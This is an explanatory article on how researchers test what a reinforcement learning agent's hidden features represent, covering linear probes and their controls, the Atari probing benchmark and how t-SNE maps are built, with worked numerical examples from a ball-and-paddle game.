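# Testing which states a reinforcement learning agent's features separate: linear probes, t-SNE and partial least squares

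## What does it mean for an agent's features to separate task-relevant states?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network, and its designers usually leave training to determine which aspects of the input the network represents. To find out what a trained agent represents, researchers examine the activations of a hidden layer, which they call its features. They often test whether these features separate the situations that matter for the task. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated car in city traffic, where good features would encode the positions and speeds of other vehicles but not the colour of the buildings. Testing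 this requires definitions of both "separate" and "matter for the task", and researchers currently use several definitions of the second.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

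In a small ball-and-paddle game on a grid, for example, a ball starts in the top row and drops one row per step, moving diagonally and bouncing off the side walls. The agent controls a paddle in the bottom row and at each step moves it one column left, one column right, or not at all. The game ends when the ball reaches the bottom row, and the agent scores 1 point if the paddle is in the ball's column and 0 otherwise. The state consists of the ball's row, column and heading, and the paddle's column.

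A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. A star marks the best possible policy, π∗, and its values, V∗ and Q∗. With γ = 0.9, a point received on the third move from now adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return.

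Agents often receive an observation instead of the full state. In the game, a single frame shows where the ball is but not whether it is heading left or right, so two different states can look identical. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022) classes Atari games played from pixels as partially observable for this kind of reason. One remedy is to feed the network the last few frames together. Another is to use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

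### From observation to features to action

In either case the network first computes a vector of features from recent observations,

zₜ = φ(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₙ),

and then computes an action or a set of values from that vector. The function φ is a stack of layers, each of which typically applies a linear transformation followed by a simple nonlinear one. The last step is plainer. The final layer of a neural network is usually linear, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), a thesis on how trained networks generalise, points out, so an agent's action values are just its last features multiplied by a set of weights. For a network with one output per action this gives

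Q(o, a) = wₐ · z + bₐ,

where wₐ is the weight vector for action a and bₐ is a constant.

### Linear separability

Suppose a researcher has collected feature vectors z₁, …, zₙ and given each a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, for example +1 where the ball will land to the right of the paddle. The two groups are linearly separable if some weight vector w and constant b satisfy

yᵢ(w · zᵢ + b) > 0 for every i.

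The boundary w · z + b = 0 is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent, in a hidden layer with hundreds of dimensions. Features seldom separate the states perfectly, so researchers normally report how well they separate them, such as the share of new points that fall on the correct side of the boundary.

Suppose the network has only two features, the column where the ball will land and the column of the paddle, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The label "ball lands to the right of the paddle" is separable with w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The point (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.5 and the point (0.2, 0.6) scores −0.4.

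Suppose the label is instead "ball and paddle end up in the same half of the screen". The points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) get +1, while (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) get −1. No straight line separates the two pairs, because both have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). A linear function's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends, so a function that separated the pairs would have to be both positive and negative at (0.5, 0.5). The two features still determine the label completely. If the network also computed the product (z₁ − 0.5)(z₂ − 0.5), which is 0.09 for the first pair and −0.09 for the second, a flat boundary would separate them.

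The features of trained agents can also contain information that is not linearly available. Wang (2020), in *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, trained agents in a small maze, some of which also learned to reconstruct their input image. A decoder network could rebuild the image, including the agent's position, from these agents' features, but a linear probe could not predict that position with high accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes more generally from later work that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe cannot recover.

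If an agent's output layer is linear and it picks the action with the highest value, its last-layer features z are always linearly separable by the action it chooses, even when it chooses badly. The agent prefers right to left exactly where (w_right − w_left) · z + (b_right − b_left) > 0, and the boundary of that region is flat. A researcher learns more by testing whether the features separate states by the best action or by some other fact about the environment, or by testing an earlier layer.

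### Three meanings of "task-relevant"

The clearest definitions come from work on state abstraction, which studies when an agent can treat several states as one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best action or any action's value, so the agent can treat all squares at the same distance from the exit as one state.

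*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five rules for merging states. A difference between two states is task-relevant under a rule if the rule forbids merging them. Three of the rules give useful meanings of "task-relevant", and the table applies each to two states from the ball-and-paddle game. In state A, the ball lands on the next step, one column to the right of the paddle. In state B, it lands in three steps, three columns to the right.

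| Test | Two states may merge if | States A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | π∗(s₁) = π∗(s₂) | Pass: the best move is right in both |
| Action values | Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a | Fail: moving right is worth 1 in A and 0.81 in B |
| Rewards and transitions | for every action, the reward is the same and so is the probability of moving into each merged group | Fail: moving right earns 1 point and ends the game in A; in B it earns nothing and play goes on |

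An agent whose features were identical in A and B could still play both perfectly. But no probe of any kind could predict from those features whether the ball is about to land, so a low probe score on that question would not be evidence of a bad policy.

States that match in rewards and transitions also match in action values, and states that match in action values share a best action. Neither implication always holds in reverse. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives 0.9 points now and a state that leads to 1 point one step later can have equal action values although their immediate rewards differ.

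Merging states that share a best action loses nothing if that action is already known, but it can make the action harder to find. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning over such merged groups can return an inferior policy, and that Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience, can settle on values that are highest for the wrong action. In their example grid world, the best action depended only on the horizontal coordinate, yet a planner that kept only that coordinate found a suboptimal policy. A stricter rule, which also requires the best action to have the same value in both states, kept both coordinates, and planning then worked. Features that are good enough for choosing actions may therefore be a poor basis for further learning.

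The distinction also appears inside trained networks. Many agents have two parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates values. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues' *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The most compressed features that still let the actor choose the best action have just two settings, one for "accept" and one for "reject". These features pass the best-action test, but their current setting carries no information about the next one.

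Garcin and colleagues measured real networks trained with the algorithm PPO on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared features with agents that had separate features for each, using mutual information, which captures both linear and nonlinear dependence. With separate features, the mutual information between one step's features and the next step's was 96% lower in the actor and 324% higher in the critic. A researcher can therefore find little or much information about what happens next in the same agent, depending on which part they probe. The actor's features still did not match the two-setting ideal. Their information about state values rose by 37%, nearly as much as the 41% rise in the critic's features.

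Authors who report well-separated states can mean different properties, because they do not all use the same test. Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, want features to cluster states that share an optimal action. Echchahed and Castro want nearby features to yield similar values, which is closer to the action-value test. Wang's maze probe tested for the agent's position, a state variable the researcher chose without reference to any of the three rules.

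### Three methods, and which of them see the labels

Guillet and colleagues applied three methods to the same features, and the methods differ in what they receive.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression model trained on frozen features to predict a known label, such as the ball's column. Because the probe is fitted to the labels, its score is meaningful only on data it was not trained on.

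t-SNE draws high-dimensional feature vectors as points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near. It never sees the labels; the researcher colours the points afterwards and looks for groups.

Partial least squares (PLS) finds the directions in feature space that covary most with given labels or values. Because it uses the labels to find these directions, a plot along them is biased towards showing the separation the researcher is looking for.

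### Decodable, used, understood

Suppose a linear probe predicts the ball's landing column almost perfectly on new frames. This result directly supports the claim that the landing column can be decoded from the features. It is also easy to infer two stronger claims that the result does not directly support.

High probe accuracy does not establish that the agent uses the information the probe finds. If the agent did use it, changing that information inside the network would change the paddle's movement in the way one would predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting networks, notes that a network can carry information its later layers never access, such as leftovers from earlier processing.

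Experiments on transformers, the network design behind most language models, show that probes can read variables a model hardly relies on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined models that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, and the top of the stack, which is the most recent unclosed bracket. Erasing the directions that carried depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the connection that delivered the top of the stack severely damaged it.

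*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in vision transformers that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from middle-layer activations, but swapping those activations between images flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but those activations no longer influenced the answer. None of these models was a reinforcement learning agent, so the results don't show how often probe accuracy and influence differ in agents. They do show that a probe's score can't be treated as a measure of whether a model uses the information.

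The other claim, that the agent understands its task, has no standard measurement. It also covers situations outside the data a researcher uses to fit a probe, such as what the agent would do if the ball moved twice as fast or the screen were wider. Guillet and colleagues cite earlier work on platform games in which a policy can be optimal on one level by relying on the background scenery and progress indicators, ignoring where the platforms and enemies are. On that level, the agent's features could separate states by best action very well, and an experiment could confirm that the agent acts on those features. The same policy might fail on a level with different scenery.

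## How is a linear probe trained on an agent, and what makes its score meaningful?

Researchers who report that they can decode some fact from an agent's features have usually fitted a linear probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in 2016 in *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared how well the classifiers did, without changing the network itself. Researchers fit probes to agents in the same way. What a probe's score means depends on how the researcher chose the test data and what they compare the score with.

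### Fitting the probe

The researcher first freezes the agent's weights. The agent then plays a number of episodes, each a complete game. At each step, the researcher stores the feature vector zᵢ and a label yᵢ. In a simulator, the label can come directly from the program's variables. For the ball-and-paddle game, it might be 1 when the ball will land to the right of the paddle and 0 otherwise. Other labels can be used when the true state is unavailable. Echchahed and Castro describe 2024 work in which Zhang and colleagues probed for the reward in a state and the action an expert would take there.

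Next, the researcher should set aside whole episodes for testing, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the researcher splits shuffled frames instead, almost every test frame has a close copy in the training data, usually with the same label, and the probe can score well from this resemblance alone.

The problem is worse for labels that stay the same throughout an episode. Suppose a maze shows the agent a cue at the start, left or right, and the researcher wants to know whether the agent still remembers it fifty steps later. A hundred such episodes give 5,000 feature vectors but only 100 independent labels. The features may also reflect details specific to each episode, such as the texture of the walls. A probe tested on other frames from the same episodes can then score highly by learning which texture went with which cue, even if the agent has forgotten the cue. Those associations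 don't help the probe on new episodes. In their study of simulated drones, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted their probes on episodes from 250 random seeds and tested them on episodes from 250 others.

For a label with two values, the usual probe is logistic regression. It turns a feature vector into a probability,

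pᵢ = σ(w · zᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and a fitting program searches for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum penalises confident mistakes most. If the true label is 1, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term keeps the weights small, and the researcher chooses its strength λ using a validation set, separate from the training and test data. The probe predicts 1 when pᵢ exceeds 0.5, which is exactly when the features lie on the positive side of the hyperplane w · z + b = 0.

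A probe for a label with many possible values has one weight vector per value. For numerical labels, such as a distance, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus the same penalty on the weights.

### Accuracy, recovery and F1

Suppose 800 of 1,000 test frames have the label 0 and 200 have the label 1, and a probe gets 900 right. Its accuracy is 0.90. A rule that always answers 0 gets 0.80 without looking at the features at all. Recovery measures how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

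recovery = (accuracy − majority rate) / (1 − majority rate) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

Two probes with the same accuracy, and so the same recovery, can still make very different mistakes:

| Rule | Right on the 800 | Right on the 200 | Accuracy | Recovery | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 800 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Probe A | 780 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
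| Probe B | 700 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on each label. For probe A, that is the average of 780/800 and 120/200. With two labels, a rule that ignores the features scores 0.50 on average, even if one label is much more common than the other.

F1 also accounts for false alarms. Precision is the share of the probe's 1s that are correct, and recall is the share of the true 1s that the probe finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Probe A labels 140 frames as 1 and is right on 120 of them, so for that label it has a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.71. Its F1 for the label 0 is 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average over labels, here 0.82, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

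For numerical labels, Conrad and colleagues reported an equivalent of recovery, which is 1 minus the mean squared error after scaling each target to have a standard deviation of 1. A probe that always guesses the average scores about 0, and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Why a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels

A flat boundary may look too simple to produce a good score on labels that have nothing to do with the features. In a wide layer, though, a linear probe can fit almost anything it is fitted to. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide N points in d dimensions. If the points are in general position (in the plane, this means that no three lie on one line), the number of two-way labellings that some hyperplane can produce is

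C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to d.

Four points in the plane have 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 that a straight line can separate. For the four corners of a square, the other two are the "same half of the screen" labelling and its reverse.

When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term and equals 2ᴺ, so a separating hyperplane exists for every labelling. With a 512-unit layer and 513 frames, a researcher could label the frames by tossing a coin and still find a probe that classifies every one correctly. With 1,026 frames, a separating hyperplane exists for exactly half of the labellings, and with 1,200 frames, for fewer than one in a million.

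When the features outnumber the training samples, perfect accuracy on the training frames is therefore no evidence that the features separate the states. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would be right about half the time on new frames.

The relevant N can also be much smaller than the number of frames, because nearly identical frames add little. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must remember a cue while walking down a corridor and then turn left or right at a junction. They recorded 128 episodes for each trained agent and used three quarters of them to fit the probe. An episode ends with the turn, so if the agent turns on arrival, the probe has 96 junction states to learn from. The agent's recurrent state has 256 units, so Cover's formula implies that some hyperplane could fit any labelling of those 96 states. The scores are still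 meaningful because Shchendrigin and colleagues penalised large weights and tested on the other 32 episodes. Each test episode moves plain accuracy by about three percentage points, so small differences between their scores are hard to interpret.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on held-out episodes can show that it has memorised individual frames, but not that it has memorised situations that recur across episodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this in language models, where researchers commonly probe for a word's part of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the same words recur in the test text, a probe with enough capacity can score well by memorising these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus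 its accuracy on the random ones.

In the ball-and-paddle game, a researcher could toss a coin for each square the ball can occupy and label every frame with the result for the ball's square. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.95 on the real label and 0.60 on the coin-toss label, while a nonlinear probe scores 0.97 and 0.90. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 0.35 for the linear probe and 0.07 for the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe is slightly more accurate on the real label, but it can learn almost any labeling of the squares, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of how the features are arranged.

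Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in language models. On part-of-speech labels, linear probes were more selective than multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with a hidden layer, and similarly accurate. On a harder grammatical task, the MLPs were more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang could often make them more selective while losing little accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often didn't help.

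Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes low selectivity as a sign that one cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on something spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where it was misleading. One probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it appear to be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the control test assumes the features don't already encode the control task, and that this assumption can be false.

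In the game, if an agent's features included one unit for each square of the grid, a linear probe could store each square's coin toss in a separate weight. Its selectivity would then be near zero on any real label that depends only on the ball's square, even though the features separate those squares perfectly.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. This total reflects both the probe's errors and the effort of learning the labels, so an arbitrary assignment that the probe has to memorise item by item takes many bits. According to the paper, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings, whereas selectivity does.

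In sequential data a probe can also get its score from the clock. The ball falls one row per step, so any label that becomes more common late in the game is partly predictable from the time step. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handled a comparable problem in language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed, and transplants from early positions succeeded more often. The paper used two controls. One gave all states at the same position a single random label, so only position could help. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which removed everything except position. Against the second control, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The probes had therefore picked up something beyond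 the clock. (These selectivities are differences in AUROC, a ranking score explained below, and not in accuracy.)

Shuffling labels at random, frame by frame, is a weaker test. Nothing in the training data then predicts the test labels, so even a probe with enormous capacity will score at chance on held-out data. The shuffle is still useful for detecting leaks between the training and test sets. For sequences, it is better to move whole series of labels from one episode to another, which preserves how labels change over time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with networks that track a hidden quantity through a sequence of symbols, such as whether a count is odd or even. On the odd-or-even task, where chance was 0.5000, probes trained on the moved labels averaged between 0.4980 and 0.5020, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 0.9997.

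### Comparisons with the input, an untrained network and a nonlinear probe

A probe can be accurate and selective but show nothing about what the agent learned, because the information may already have been linearly available in the input. If the ball has its own colour channel, a linear probe on the raw pixels can find the ball's column exactly by weighting each pixel by its column number. A perfect score on the agent's features then shows only that the network kept this information.

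By contrast, no linear probe on the pixels can separate states by the "same half of the screen" label. Each of the four combinations of ball and paddle positions is the ball's pixel pattern plus the paddle's, so the midpoint argument applies again. If a probe on the features succeeds, the network must have combined the ball and paddle positions.

Even then, the probe's score may not be due to training. A layer with random weights also combines its inputs nonlinearly, and a large enough one will by chance make many labels linearly separable that were not separable in the input. To check for this, the researcher fits the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights and subtracts its score from the trained network's. Only the difference is evidence of something the agent acquired by training. The check matters especially for recurrent networks, which retain traces of recent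 inputs even with random weights.

A nonlinear probe can show whether the linear probe missed information because it was restricted to flat boundaries. If the nonlinear probe scores much higher, either the features encode the information nonlinearly or the probe computed the answer from simpler information in the features, and the researcher needs a control task to tell which. If it scores no higher, the linear probe probably missed little that a nonlinear probe of that size could find. In *Refit the Probe*, some linear probes for the depth of nested brackets scored only 0.560 and 0.572 in two layers, and an MLP scored slightly lower, at 0.525 and 0.517.

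Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined several of these comparisons in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, a study of language-model agents that work through long tasks by calling tools. As the record of past steps grows, such an agent may need to condense old material (compression) or look up something it has already removed (recall). Another language model labelled 72,912 decision points from 600 questions according to whether each operation was needed. Wang and colleagues tried to predict these labels from a frozen model's final hidden state just before the next action, keeping all data about one question on the same side of the train-test split.

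Because moments of need were the minority, they multiplied the cost of errors on them by ρ, the number of negative training examples divided by the number of positive ones. This weighting raises the probe's ideal output above the true probability. If one example in five is positive, ρ is 4, and a state with a true probability of 0.2 gets an ideal output of 0.5. They therefore chose the cut-off between yes and no on validation data. Their main score, AUROC, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

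| What the classifier received | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the record and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same plus the last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in recent text | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Embedding of recent text | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state, linear probe | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, MLP probe | 0.827 | 0.763 |

The first row shows that the length of the record alone is enough to get most of the hidden state's 0.831 score for compression, so that score is less impressive than it would look without the comparison. The gap of 0.08 between the two scores is also not large compared with the variation across the five data splits, where the standard deviation was 0.066 for the length-based score and 0.036 for the hidden state. The result for recall is stronger because length predicts recall barely better than chance.

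The comparison is less fair to the text-based classifiers, because they saw only the two most recent blocks of interaction while the hidden state reflected the whole record. Wang and colleagues also computed hidden states from an input cut down to the task description and the last two blocks. Probes on those states scored 0.776 for compression and 0.761 for recall, still clearly higher than the text classifiers with a similarly short input. The MLP does no better than the linear probe, despite having over a million parameters to the probe's 4,097, so there is little sign of information that a linear boundary misses. Wang and colleagues claim that the hidden state predicts these needs, but not that the model acts on the direction the probe found.

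### The Atari benchmark

The best-known probing labels for reinforcement learning come from *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand et al., 2019). An Atari game keeps its variables in a small memory, one byte each. Anand and colleagues used the games' source code to identify which byte holds each variable, and published labels for 22 games. The labels cover the locations of the player's character, small objects such as a ball, and other objects; the score, clock and lives; and miscellaneous variables.

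Anand and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable. Each probe was a 256-way classifier because a byte can take 256 values. They fitted it on 35,000 frames, validated it on 5,000 and tested it on 10,000, and made sure no test frame also appeared in the training set. They reported F1, which suits variables that have the same value most of the time.

The benchmark compares ways of learning features without rewards, not agents that have learned to play. Two of the methods are generative: a variational autoencoder, which compresses a frame and reconstructs it, and a network that predicts future pixels. Two are contrastive, meaning they train a network to give related frames similar features and unrelated frames different ones. These are contrastive predictive coding and Anand and colleagues' own method, ST-DIM, which matches parts of one frame with the next frame.

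The results table has three more columns for comparison. The majority-class column shows what a probe can score without features. The column for a convolutional network with random weights shows what the architecture provides before training. The supervised column indicates how much of each variable a network trained directly on the labels can extract from the frames.

ST-DIM had by far the highest mean F1 of the methods that learned without labels, and the contrastive methods generally beat the generative ones. A likely reason is that a generative model can reconstruct nearly all of an image while leaving out a ball, which covers only a few pixels. The supervised network still scored well above ST-DIM, which shows that the frames contained information a linear probe could not recover from ST-DIM's features. If the supervised network had scored equally low, the more likely explanation would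 have been that some variables weren't visible on the screen.

Meng (2023) later used the same protocol in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, keeping the network design and probe settings to compare new methods with ST-DIM on 20 games.

### How the choice of episodes changes the score

Anand and colleagues' results by game and by type of variable come from agents that pressed buttons at random. Meng also used random play, and cites their suggestion that it can be a better source of data than trained agents. But a random player rarely gets far into a game, so the scores mostly measure how well features separate early situations.

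On-policy data, from the trained agent's own play, have the opposite problem. A skilled agent keeps the paddle under the ball, so when the ball is about to land, the label "paddle is in the right column" might be true in 95% of frames. A probe with an accuracy of 0.96 then has a recovery of only (0.96 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.20. The same features might give a far higher recovery on data from a clumsy player, because that player produces more frames where the label is false. Comparing two agents' raw scores can therefore be misleading if each agent collects its own test data.

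Filtering episodes by outcome also changes the score. In one of the mazes that Shchendrigin and colleagues built, runes on the corridor floor change the correct turn. One rune reverses it, another cancels the next rune and another repeats the last one. At the junction, a linear probe on the agent's recurrent state predicted the required turn with a balanced accuracy of 0.70. Fitting and testing the probe only on episodes in which the agent succeeded raised this to 0.87.

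The filter keeps only successful episodes, in which the agent takes the required turn. A probe for the correct answer may therefore be detecting only the agent's own choice. Failed episodes are needed to distinguish the two, so the score of 0.87 is weaker evidence that the features encode the correct answer than it appears.

The size of the jump is also puzzling. Shchendrigin and colleagues measured a success rate of 1.00 for these agents on 300 other episodes of the same task. If failures were that rare in the probe episodes, removing them should have changed almost nothing. Either the probe episodes contained many more failures, or some other difference between the two fits contributed.

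In a different experiment, agents walked through a series of corridors, each with a new cue. At the junction, a probe could still identify the previous corridor's cue, which was no longer useful. The agent might have remembered that cue, or it might have been predictable from the current one. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers balanced the four combinations of old and new cue and fitted a separate probe for each value of the new cue. Probes on the recurrent state still scored 0.99 at decoding the old cue, compared with 0.48 when its labels were shuffled, so the agent had kept information it no longer needed.

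### When a probe fails

A low score can have causes other than missing information. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 96. They replaced its usual linear output layer with an MLP. The network answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the hidden states that fed the MLP reached only about 20%. The answer was recoverable from those states, since the MLP used them to produce it. The linear probe also succeeded in the training runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle.

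Saurez and colleagues argue that a network has to make its answer linearly available when its output layer is linear, but not when that layer is nonlinear. The same reasoning applies to the maze agents that Shchendrigin and colleagues probed. These agents pass their features through an MLP before choosing an action, so they could turn correctly every time even if the required turn were not linearly separable in the probed layer.

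A probe can also fail because it was fitted under different conditions from those in which it is tested. Shchendrigin and colleagues fitted probes in corridors of length 20 and tested them in corridors of length 50. The probe for the current cue still scored 0.95, but the probe for the previous cue fell to 0.52, which is chance. That score alone would have suggested that the agent's features no longer encoded the previous cue. However, a new probe for that cue, fitted at length 50, scored 0.98. The features still encoded the cue, but along a direction that changed with the time since the agent had seen it.

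Conrad and colleagues designed their drone study around this distinction. Their agent steers a simulated aircraft past ten others with patchy sensor data, so it has to remember where things were. Under normal conditions, linear probes on its 64-unit memory scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the aircraft's own position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest other aircraft. Scores for the same quantities were between 0.72 and 0.84 for ten steps earlier and between 0.55 and 0.64 for thirty steps earlier. The highest score, 0.91, was for the agent's next action, which the network computes from that memory.

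In one flight of each matched pair, a supervisor then took over the steering for 10 or 20 steps before handing control back. A probe fitted on normal flights might do worse afterwards because the agent's memory has lost the information or because it holds the information in a different arrangement. For example, the original probe might score 0.80 on normal flights and 0.50 on interrupted ones, while a new probe fitted on interrupted flights scores 0.75 on them. The change of arrangement would then account for 0.25 of the 0.30 drop, and the remaining 0.05 would come from information that a linear probe can no longer read.

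Conrad and colleagues separated these causes in two ways. They estimated how much extra error came from applying the old probe to changed features and subtracted it, and they also fitted a new probe for each condition, as in the example. Most of the corrected gaps remained positive, so interruptions did reduce what a linear probe could recover. The gaps were largest for the agent's next action and for facts about the past, and generally smaller for the present situation. This pattern would be expected if the memory had degraded, since new sensor readings can restore the agent's information about the present but not about the past. Flights with larger gaps also failed more often. In the quarter of flights with the smallest gaps, 39% failed where the matched uninterrupted flight succeeded, compared with 54% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

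Even after these corrections, Conrad and colleagues do not conclude that the missing information is permanently lost. Both measures use linear probes, and they suggest repeating the test with nonlinear ones. A score near chance shows only that this kind of probe, fitted on these episodes, could not recover the label. There is stronger evidence that the information is absent if a probe refitted under the new conditions and a nonlinear probe both fail, while the same procedure succeeds on another label that the agent is known to encode.

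## What can a t-SNE map of an agent's features show?

A probe can find only distinctions that the researcher has already labelled. Many researchers therefore also map the features with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which needs no labels. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008. The researcher looks for groups on the map and then works out what the states in each group have in common. Some groups reflect distinctions the agent has learned, but others come from the way the game unfolds or from t-SNE itself.

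### How the algorithm places the points

The algorithm first converts distances between feature vectors into probabilities. For states i and j,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every state except i. The width σᵢ sets how fast the probability falls with distance. Suppose σᵢ is 1 and there are three other states, at distances 1, 2 and 4. The numerators are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.0003, so the probabilities are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005. The state at distance 4 hardly counts as a neighbour.

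The researcher doesn't set the widths directly but chooses a perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. The perplexity of state i's probabilities is

2ᴴ, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

A state with k equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of exactly k, so perplexity is a rough count of neighbours. In the example, the perplexity is 1.6. The algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until every state has the chosen perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of states, n, which gives pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

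Next, the algorithm gives each state a position uᵢ on the map and computes similarities there with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖uₖ − uₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs k and l.

This similarity falls off much more slowly at long range. In the example, the numerator was 0.0003 at distance 4, and the map formula's numerator drops that low only at a distance of about 55. Moderately distant states can therefore spread out on the map. Without the slow fall-off, they would crowd into the middle, because a plane has far less room around a point than a space with hundreds of dimensions. The slow fall-off also creates the wide gaps that make many t-SNE maps look clearly divided.

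The algorithm then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

A pair of states adds a lot to the t-SNE loss if the states are neighbours in feature space (high pᵢⱼ) but far apart on the map (low qᵢⱼ). If pᵢⱼ is almost zero, the pair's own term is almost zero wherever the two points lie. Placing them close together then raises the loss only indirectly, because all the qᵢⱼ must add up to 1.

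The gradient for one point is

∂KL/∂uᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ) / (1 + ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²).

Gradient descent moves the point in the opposite direction, towards states that are too far away on the map and away from states that are too close. Most programs exaggerate the attraction at first so that groups can form. The process can settle into many arrangements, so two runs on the same features may give different maps.

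### Which properties survive

t-SNE is best at preserving local neighbourhoods. It largely discards the size of a group. If every distance in the example were ten times larger (10, 20 and 40), the algorithm would choose a σᵢ of 10 and arrive at the same probabilities. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two came out about the same size.

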